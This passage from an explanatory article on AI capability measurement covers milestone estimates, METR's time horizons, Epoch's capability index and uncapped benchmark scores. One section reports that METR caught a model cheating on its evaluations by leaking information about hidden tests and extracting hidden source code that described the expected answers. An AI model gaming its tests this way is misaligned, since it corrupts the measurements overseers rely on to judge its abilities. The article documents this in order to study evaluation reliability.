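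When they graded only the final answer, it fell outside for seven of the ten, and the milestone method consistently underestimated success because agents had reached the right answer without passing all the milestones in the expected order. In the three-milestone example, an agent that also has a 1 percent chance of solving the task in a way the tester didn't foresee succeeds 1.1 percent of the time, 11 times the estimate. In a safety test, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate because it can hide a dangerous ability.

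The tasks were chosen to suit the method, since each part depended on the one before. In more open-ended work, such as finding several faults in a large program, agents have even more freedom to work in a different order.

### Estimates from expert help

Phuong and colleagues had another method for tasks on which the agent couldn't get past a milestone. At every step, the model proposes several ways to continue, and the tester ranks them by how probable the model considers each one. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first that seems likely to help. If the expert's choice is number *i*, the estimated success rate is multiplied by

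1 / (*i* × (*i* + 1)).

The first choice on the list contributes a factor of 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. The estimate gets lower as the agent needs more help from the expert.

The estimate halves at each step even when the agent needs no help. If a task has ten easy steps and the model's first proposal is always right, the estimate is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent, although the agent would succeed every time. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were too low on all their tasks and had little relation to the real success rates. They concluded that both methods reduce random error but introduce bias, and that the expert method is worse. They suggest adapting techniques that other fields use to estimate the probability of rare events, but they didn't test any on agents.

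### What a record of failures can prove

Sometimes the agent fails every attempt at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a record shows about an agent that is allowed many attempts. In the paper's example, a task has four milestones and the agent has failed ten attempts at each. The tester wants to claim, with 97.5 percent confidence, that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task within a certain number of attempts. Each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt.

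The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. After forty failures, the success rate at every milestone could still be about 9 percent, which would make the probability of four successes in a row about 0.006 percent. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the claim holds for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the claim holds for up to 10 attempts.

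The same 40 failures can therefore support either a fairly reassuring claim or a very weak one, depending on whether an agent in real use could save its progress and resume after a mistake. A tester who reports only the failures leaves out that information.

Both figures also depend on the assumptions that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, and that it never does better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state these assumptions, but a record of failures can't confirm them. The assumption about other routes caused trouble in the earlier experiment, where agents often reached the right answer without following the planned milestones.

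## Scales in human working time and combined indices

A point on a benchmark doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress, because the designer decides how much each part of a task is worth. Human working time, meaning how long a task takes a person, is easier to interpret. Even someone who has never seen the benchmark can tell that an agent that completes four-hour tasks is ahead of one that completes half-hour tasks. Another approach is to combine the scores from many benchmarks into one index. METR measures AI progress in human working time, and Epoch AI runs the best-known combined index. Both measures have risen much more steadily than most single benchmarks.

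### How METR measures a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times professionals it hires from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

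The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human working time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 percent, so *h* is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. This is the item response model with the logarithm of working time in place of difficulty.

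If the 80 percent horizon is a fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon, β is about 0.86. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of four hours then completes 80 percent of 48-minute tasks and 20 percent of 20-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR wants tasks that are hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

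Human working time predicts success well, but tasks of equal length can still differ a lot in difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why the line is steadier than a benchmark score

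The next table uses METR's curve to show how one series of agents would score on three benchmarks, each with tasks of a single length. The agents' horizon doubles every four months.

| Month | 50% horizon | Score on 15-minute tasks | Score on 4-hour tasks | Score on 64-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 50% | 8% | 1% |
| 8 | 1 hour | 77% | 23% | 3% |
| 16 | 4 hours | 92% | 50% | 8% |
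| 24 | 16 hours | 97% | 77% | 23% |
| 32 | 64 hours | 99% | 92% | 50% |

Each benchmark is informative for only part of the period. The first is nearly saturated by month 24, while the third shows almost no progress during the first year. METR's suite contains both short and long tasks, so some are usually close to the agent's level. The horizon has no maximum, and it quadruples from each row to the next.

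*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. Journalist Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists METR's estimates, including 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last two estimates imply a doubling time of about three and a half months.

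A steady line on this scale doesn't guarantee steady progress in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly evenly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

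The time horizon can therefore also jump when a small gain in ability moves a model across the flat region. Most of the growth from GPT-4 to o1 happened there. But the faster growth after o1 came where each doubling is harder, so correcting for the flat region would make the recent acceleration look stronger.

### How long a rise should take

The horizon can be used to predict how quickly scores should rise on a benchmark whose tasks are all the same length. If the horizon doubles every four months and the failure rate is constant, a score takes about 7 months to rise from 10 to 50 percent, because the horizon has to grow 3.3-fold. With METR's curve and an 80 percent horizon a fifth as long as the 50 percent one, the same rise takes about 15 months, because the horizon has to grow 13-fold.

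The second prediction depends heavily on the ratio between the two horizons, which was between a sixth and a quarter in METR's original paper. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a much larger gap, with horizons of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success and 27 minutes at 80 percent. If that ratio held for later models, the rise from 10 to 50 percent would take about 22 months.

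The following table applies both curves to the actual starting and final scores of the jumps recorded earlier. It assumes that horizons doubled every seven months for MATH and every four months for the others.

| Benchmark | Rise in best score | Prediction with constant failure rate | Prediction with METR's curve | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% to 50.3% | 14 months | 31 months | about 16 months |
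| SWE-bench | 3.8% to 53% | 9 months | 22 months | 7 to 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% to 75.7% | 14 months | 27 months | 7 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 8.6% to 54% | 8 months | 17 months | 7 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% to 97.6% | 28 months | 45 months | at most 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% to 62.7% | 14 months | 39 months | at most 6 months |

Assuming a constant failure rate, the predicted time is within about two months of the observed time for MATH, SWE-bench and ARC-AGI-2. Ordinary growth in the horizon could therefore have produced these three jumps, if the tasks were similar enough. The match for SWE-bench is partly luck, because the record switched to an easier set of tasks partway through.

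The other three rises took half the predicted time or less, so they probably had additional causes. On ARC-AGI-1, the o3 preview used far more computing per puzzle than earlier models and had trained on the public puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, better reasoning, practice on similar games and the squared scoring formula may all have contributed. The corrections to FrontierMath explain very little of the difference, because counting only the sound problems gives a starting score of about 8 percent and shortens the predicted time by one month.

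These predictions are rough, because nobody has shown that human working time measures the difficulty of grid puzzles well, and horizons in mathematics may grow faster than in software. METR's curve also reflects the mixed difficulty of its tasks, so scores on a benchmark with more uniform tasks should rise faster than the curve implies, even if progress is steady.

Work inside an AI company provides a test with more varied tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks on their own in March and October. The predictions in the table start from the March figures and assume a four-month doubling time.

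| Estimated human time | March | October, constant failure rate | October, METR's curve | October, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 65% | 46% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 55% | 30% | 35% |

METR's curve does much better here, probably because the tasks were very mixed. In a separate breakdown, agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Success rose quickly, but a forecast of a jump within seven months would have been wrong.

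### Where the scale runs out

METR can't measure an agent's horizon well without tasks that the agent often fails. The tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, but only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. For the 14 models it retested, METR (2026) reports that the new estimates mostly lay within the earlier confidence intervals.

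The lack of long tasks matters most for the best models. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has stressed how noisy such estimates are. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Five tasks give only a rough estimate of an agent's time horizon. Suppose METR had results only for five tasks of equal length. If the agent solved three, METR's curve would put its horizon at 1.6 times the length of those tasks. If it solved two, the horizon would be 0.6 times their length. One task changes the estimate by a factor of about 2.6, which is more than five months of progress at the recent pace. METR also uses results on shorter tasks, but if the agent solves nearly all of those, they mostly provide a lower limit on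 its horizon.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview exhausted the suite only at a 50 percent success rate, which he considers a low bar, and that plenty of room remains at 80 or 95 percent. He is right about 80 percent, where the horizon for Mythos Preview was about four hours, a length at which METR has many more tasks. But requiring a higher success rate only delays the problem. If the 80 percent horizon is a fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon, it will reach the same limit about nine months later.

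Time horizons at much higher success rates are hard to measure. On METR's curve, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours has a 99 percent horizon of less than five minutes. To measure the 99 percent horizon, METR would need a large number of very short tasks, and even one or two broken ones could spoil the result.

### How cheating changes the horizon

Longer tasks can't fix a measurement if the agent exploits the test to get its answers. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

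METR could count runs in which the agent cheats as failures, count them as successes or leave them out, and each choice gives a different horizon. Suppose an agent solves 40 percent of eight-hour tasks honestly, cheats on 20 percent and fails the rest.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | 50% horizon on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 40% | 5 hours |
| Left out | 50% | 8 hours |
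| Counts as success | 60% | 13 hours |

None of these values is clearly correct. Counting every case as a failure assumes that the agent couldn't have solved the task honestly. Leaving the cases out assumes that it cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks, although it may cheat mainly when it gets stuck. METR adds that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the horizon can change even when the model's ability doesn't.

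### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger set of results that addresses some of these problems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focus on skills that could speed up AI research. They use time horizons and a new index called the MCI. The paper's full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

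METR's update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America, which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially on work that a program can check. METR also added tasks that depend on judgement, where progress is much harder to track.

In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These categories are broad, so a model could improve for months and then appear to move up all at once.

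METR had already used fewer and harder tasks in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before release on only five (METR, 2026). One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another was a set of conceptual arguments. Such tasks may be closer to real research, but five results are not enough to fit a curve across many task lengths. Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

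### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI avoids the need for one very wide test by linking many narrower ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method uses the item response model but treats a whole benchmark as a single question. Each AI model gets a capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which multiplies the gap between capability and difficulty. Epoch fits these values to reproduce all the known scores as closely as possible.

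The links come from models that took more than one test. Suppose every slope is 1. Model A scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark and 12 percent on a medium one, so the medium benchmark is two units harder. Model B scores 50 percent on the medium benchmark and 12 percent on a hard one, so the hard benchmark is two units harder still. Model C took only the hard benchmark and scored 50 percent. C is therefore four units above A, although the two never took the same test.

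These links are weakest when scores are close to 0% or 100%. On a benchmark with 200 tasks, solving two tasks instead of one raises the estimated capability by 0.7 units, while solving 101 instead of 100 raises it by 0.02. Epoch therefore needs tests on which both older and newer models score near the middle of the range.

Benchmark scores don't determine where the scale's zero lies or how large a unit is. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 50 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ECI score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with 160 points isn't twice as capable as one with 80.

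The method uses no information about release dates or computing, yet the estimated capabilities rise roughly in a straight line over time. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Progress became faster, but the estimates did not jump the way scores on single benchmarks have.

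In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and GPT-5.6 Sol 162, a difference equal to about three and a half months of normal progress. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol scored 7.8 percent. Most of that rise of about 55 percentage points therefore seems specific to ARC-AGI-3.

The index is steady partly because it averages over different skills. Astra scores 170 on a version that includes only mathematics and 164 on one for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. A sudden gain in one skill will barely change the overall index if other scores stay the same. The index is useful for following general progress, but a government worried about one dangerous skill still needs to test that skill. A high index doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. When Hong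 tested models on Epoch's own office work, the two with the highest ECI also fell short of the standard for employees.

The two scales show fairly similar rates of progress. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. Both measures rely mainly on well-defined tasks that can be checked automatically, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including its own index and METR's horizon, and linked the acceleration to reasoning models.

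### Whether progress itself has sped up

A change in the slope of an index can reveal an acceleration that would not be visible on single benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's August-to-October review of unpublished data at Anthropic. On Anthropic's capability index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that figure very uncertain.

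If time horizons also began to double twice as fast, the rise that takes 15 months on METR's curve would take seven or eight. Scores would then jump on benchmarks where they used to rise more slowly, even if the tasks were just as varied.

The evidence for this acceleration is hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of the information METR considered most useful from the published report. METR warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the frontier, and cites an economic analysis in which higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration.

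### How earlier forecasts turned out

Steadier scales should at least improve forecasts. METR's original paper put the horizon of o3, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes. Extending the trend to February 2026 with a seven-month doubling time gives about five hours. A four-month doubling time gives about ten hours, much closer to METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But five hours is at the edge of that estimate's confidence interval, so this result alone can't rule out the slower trend.

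The choice of trend matters much more over longer periods. METR predicted in its paper that within five years agents would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. If a month is 167 working hours, the 50 percent horizon reaches one month in early 2029 on the slower trend and in mid-2027 on the faster one.

To forecast benchmark scores, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, first extended the trend in models' Elo ratings, which come from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the projected rating into a score. They predicted that the best agents would score 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026.

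The actual record was 80.9 percent, six points below the forecast. That is a small error for a forecast made a year ahead, and much better than extending a flat line. But the forecast relied on a smooth trend in ability, so it couldn't account for faulty tasks. OpenAI's audit suggests that these limited honest scores to about 84 percent, so the forecast was probably above the highest score an agent could honestly reach. The researchers had warned that it might be too low, because it ignored recent gains from using more computation per task.

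### What an hour on the benchmark is worth at work

Even an accurate time horizon doesn't show how much ordinary work an agent can do. METR warns that its human times are probably too long, because the people it hired were new to each task and so worked more slowly than someone who knows the project would. METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. Agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

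According to the summary of a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, software package maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the SWE-bench Verified patches that passed the tests. If an agent passes the tests on 80 percent of tasks of a certain length but half of that work is unusable, its true success rate is 40 percent. Counting only the usable work would make its horizon on METR's curve eight times shorter.

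Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is much larger than METR's caveats suggest. By his calculation, agents succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, a figure he raised to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, while METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold between newcomers and specialists. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

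That can be true even though OpenAI reported rapid progress on long tasks. If we draw METR's type of curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, the 50 percent horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These short horizons are very rough because they lie far below the two task lengths used in the calculation. Still, the 16 minutes agree with Naam's figure, and METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 followed a similar pattern, with a record horizon at 50 percent but no clear advance at 80.

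METR reports that the two horizons have followed very similar trends on its own tasks. But in OpenAI's data, agents got much better at sometimes completing long tasks, while their reliability on short ones barely improved. A company that can check results and throw away failed attempts gains a lot from this, but one that needs the work to be right four times out of five would have noticed very little change between March and October.

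## Objectives with no top score

METR's time horizon stops being informative when the suite has too few tasks that the best agents fail, because METR scores each task only as a success or a failure. Tasks graded by a quantity remain informative for longer. If the task is to speed up a program, one agent may halve the program's running time and another may cut it to a tenth. The designer doesn't have to choose a pass mark in advance.

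### Contest scores, program speed and trained models

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025) takes 40 problems from contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. In one, a program has two seconds to choose a required number of deliveries from a large set and find a short route through their pickup and delivery points. Nobody knows the best possible answers, because finding them would take far too much computing. About 1,000 people enter each contest, which lasts either four hours or one to two weeks. The benchmark converts each result into a "performance" between roughly 0 and 3,500, based on where it would have ranked among the contestants.

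This scale measures both weak and strong systems. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o averaged 585 and o3 averaged 1,044, compared with 1,260 for people. With a pass mark of 1,600, GPT-4o would have passed none of the problems and o3 would have passed 5 percent. With a pass mark of 400, GPT-4o would have passed 75 percent and o3 97.5 percent, leaving later models almost no room to improve on o3.

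Scores can also exceed what the problem's author expected. Sakana AI, the company behind ALE-Bench, reports that its agent won a live AtCoder contest against 804 people in December 2025, using a method that beat the intended solution. That was one contest, and the agent's overall rating would have put it only 66th among active contestants. But performance is based on rank, so it stops rising once an agent beats every contestant. After that, only the underlying contest score, such as the length of the route, can improve.

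Other benchmarks measure speed. In AlgoTune, as Epoch AI describes it, an agent tries to write faster versions of 154 standard routines, such as file compression. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, instead give the agent a complete software package and a slow piece of work to speed up without breaking the package's tests. For each of 498 tasks, they calculate

speedup ratio = agent's speedup / expert's speedup.

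If the expert made the program 5 times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster, the ratio is 0.24. A patch that fails the tests counts as no speedup, so it would score 0.2 in this example. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.225 overall. Ma and colleagues, including Ofir Press, decided against scoring by the percentage of tasks solved because they expected it to be near 0 at first and near 100 later, leaving little room to compare systems.

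An uncapped score can still jump, depending on how the designer averages it. Both speed benchmarks use the harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio. Suppose the expert made every program 20 times faster, and the agent either matches the expert or fails and gets 0.05.

| Share of tasks on which the agent fails | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.53 |
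| 20% | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.95 |

The harmonic mean stays low until failures become rare and then rises steeply. On the real benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.024, and Opus 4.5 scored nine times as high nine months later.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) grades an agent by how well the models it trains perform, averaged over four small models and seven tests. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2 percent, up from 7.5 percent for the untrained models. The official versions of the same models averaged 51.1 percent. Agents sometimes beat the official versions on a single skill. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version.

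Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says there is no reason for agents to stop at 51.1 percent, the human reference score on PostTrainBench. Scores can go higher, but they can't exceed 100 because the benchmark's seven tests are themselves scored as percentages. The official models already average 87 percent on GSM8K, one of the seven.

### What a pass mark hides

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, scored the same published runs in several ways to test how much information is lost by using a pass mark. They sorted the top ten systems into groups that the benchmark can distinguish, going down the ranking and starting a new group whenever a system was significantly worse than the current group's leader. They limited the chance of any false split to 5 percent.

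ALE-Bench's official score, which has no cap, divides the top ten models into three groups. When Dong and colleagues instead counted a problem as passed if the model matched the median human, all ten fell into one group. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, and pass/fail scoring discarded the margins. Partial credit for scores below the median didn't help, because the lost information was about scores above it. With only 40 problems, Dong and colleagues are confident that the uncapped score separates at least two groups, but less confident of the third.

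This information can easily get lost. Stanford AIMS Lab's database records only whether each *ALE-Bench* answer was accepted, and the first four models listed on the lab's page for the benchmark score between 0.995 and 1.

The obvious remedy is to raise the pass mark. To test this, Dong and colleagues split 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later.

| Scoring rule | Groups in the earlier top ten | Groups in the later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task |
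|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if equal to the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass if equal to the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Partial credit, capped at the median human | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six pass marks per task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Dong and colleagues' uncapped score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Setting the pass mark at the winner's score separates some of the newest models but makes the benchmark useless for nearly all the earlier ones. Scores on that benchmark would have stayed near zero for a long time. A pass mark suited to the earlier models fails to separate the newest ones. Dong and colleagues had to reconstruct the release dates of 63 later models. When they used only the 32 with verifiable dates, the later top ten still split into three groups under their score but formed one group under the median-human mark.

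The row with six pass marks is useful for designers who prefer pass/fail results. The multiple marks give each problem a range of difficulty, which a wide benchmark otherwise needs many separate tasks to achieve. GSO, another benchmark of program speed, normally requires 95 percent of the human speedup, but its leaderboard similarly shows how the pass rate changes with other thresholds.

### The clipped log-ratio score

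Dong and colleagues' score compares a result with a baseline and a reference:

score = log(result/baseline) / log(reference/baseline),

with negative values raised to 0 and values above 3 lowered to 3. An answer that fails the basic checks also gets 0.

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds at the baseline and 25 seconds with the reference solution, and the agent gets it down to 10 seconds. The agent's score is log(10/100) / log(25/100), or about 1.66. Using speeds instead of times gives log 10 / log 4, which is the same number.

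The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, so it can use only the ratio of the result to the baseline. Credit for successive improvements should also add up, so making a program twice as fast and then five times faster again should earn the same total as a tenfold speedup. In symbols, *f*(*xy*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*), and the only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. Dividing by log(reference/baseline) sets the reference solution's score to 1. In the example, the two steps earn 0.50 and 1.16, for a total of 1.66.

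The next table compares this score with two simpler ones for the same program. Each gives 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reference.

| Running time | Speedup | Score by seconds saved | Score by added speed | Log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 1× | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 seconds | 2× | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 25 seconds | 4× | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 10× | 1.20 | 3 | 1.66 |
| 1 second | 100× | 1.32 | 33 | 3 (3.32 without the limit) |

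The score by seconds saved can never exceed 1.33, even for a program that takes no time. The score by added speed has no upper limit, but a single task with a huge speedup can outweigh dozens of others. Something like this happened when Dong and colleagues used a linear score on ALE-Bench, where the raw scores on one problem span four orders of magnitude. The top 5 percent of tasks supplied 79 percent of the total score, compared with 11 percent under a log-ratio score.

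The upper limit keeps a single task from dominating the average when its reference is barely better than the baseline. If the reference is only 1.001 times as fast as the baseline, an agent that doubles the speed gets log 2 / log 1.001, or about 693. With the limit, no task can add more than 3/*n* to the average over *n* tasks. The value 3 is a convention, and the limit affected only 4 percent of ALE-Bench runs. It does give the score a maximum, which an agent in the running-time example reaches by cutting the time to about 1.6 seconds. Dong and colleagues advise replacing the reference with a stronger one if many runs reach the limit. They also date and freeze the baseline and reference of each version, and rerun a few older agents so that scores from two versions can be put on the same scale.

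### Where the uncapped score doesn't help

More groups don't necessarily make a ranking more accurate. For the later ALE-Bench models, the log-ratio score agreed with the official contest rating slightly better than the median-human pass mark did, but the difference was within the margin of error. On other benchmarks, the new score often added little.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Groups with pass/fail | Groups with capped partial credit | Groups with the new score |
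|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 48% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 71% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (data-science contests) | 11% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Pass/fail scoring still separates the best systems on MLE-bench, while the uncapped score makes them harder to tell apart because a few contests have extreme results. Dong and colleagues use a linear version of the score for such contests, where the measured quantity has no natural zero. In METR's data, fewer than 4 percent of runs beat the human reference, so there was little above it to measure.

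SWE-fficiency confirms that the method of averaging matters. Its official score, a harmonic mean, puts all seven tested models in one group, while even a simple pass mark at the expert's speedup divides them into four.

Many existing tasks also have no suitable quantity. Dong and colleagues read the tests for all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which agents complete by typing commands, and found 18 that compare a quantity with a threshold. In one, the agent has to speed up a database query. The test measures the running time, checks that it is short enough and discards it. The researchers found no such tasks in samples of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench, another test of customer-service agents. The samples are small, so such tasks could still make up as much as 10 or 15 percent of those benchmarks.

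When a test measures a quantity, reporting the value as well as pass or fail can reveal large differences between models. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of the 18 tasks, changing the tests only to print the measured value. On one task, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every time, but the typical speedup was 10.9 times for Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two, whose result was about the same as the reference. Each model had only three attempts per task, though, and there was only weak evidence that the overall ranking would change.

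The study is about telling systems apart, so it doesn't show that scores on uncapped benchmarks rise gradually over time. An agent that can't produce a working program gets 0 however the designer scores speed. Suppose the share of working answers rises from 10 to 50 percent within a few months, and each working answer matches the reference. The average log-ratio score then rises from 0.1 to 0.5, just as a pass/fail score would. Uncapped objectives mainly help near the ceiling. They help near the floor only if even weak agents can produce something valid, as they can on ALE-Bench.

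### Progress during a single run

Scores on open-ended tasks also depend on how long the agent may work. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, followed five models on 134 tasks for at least 12 hours each. The tasks include scientific problems, software, proofs and games. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score reached so far closely followed

score after time *t* = *S* / (1 + (*m*/*t*)^β),

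where *S* is the level at which the curve flattens out, *m* is the time at which the score reaches half of *S*, and β sets how steeply it rises. This is known as a log-sigmoid curve, because it forms a symmetrical S when time is on a logarithmic scale. If *S* is 60, *m* is two hours and β is 1, the average score is 20 after one hour, 30 after two, 45 after six and 51 after twelve.

The curve fits the averages with an *R*² of at least 0.997 for each model. The researchers could predict the second half of a 12-hour run from the first 6.5 hours, with a typical error below one point. But other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, and scores on individual tasks often stayed flat for hours before suddenly jumping. The smooth curve appears only after averaging over many tasks, much as combined indices smooth out jumps in single benchmarks.

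It also describes one model working for longer, so it doesn't predict what the next model will score. *EdgeBench* separately estimates that newer models learn from their tasks faster, with the speed doubling about every three months. If *m* halved every three months while *S* stayed at 100 and β at 1, it would fall from 108 hours to 12 in about nine and a half months, and the score after 12 hours would rise from 10 to 50 percent. A benchmark with a smooth curve within each run could therefore still show a jump between models.

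### The expenditure horizon

An agent may use expensive hardware or thousands of model calls, which a comparison by time alone would miss, so METR (2026) compares agents and people by how much money they spend. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the expert below that budget and less above it, assuming that its progress slows down sooner as spending rises.

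METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. The volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes since May 2024. METR estimated, from interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates, that each further 1 percent reduction took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and model use to improve a recent version that trained in about 86 seconds.

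GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, the budget at which a person would also have gained about 1.3 percent. That budget is small compared with the roughly $250,000 worth of human work that METR estimates has gone into the speedrun. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so little can be inferred from these figures about the best agents now.

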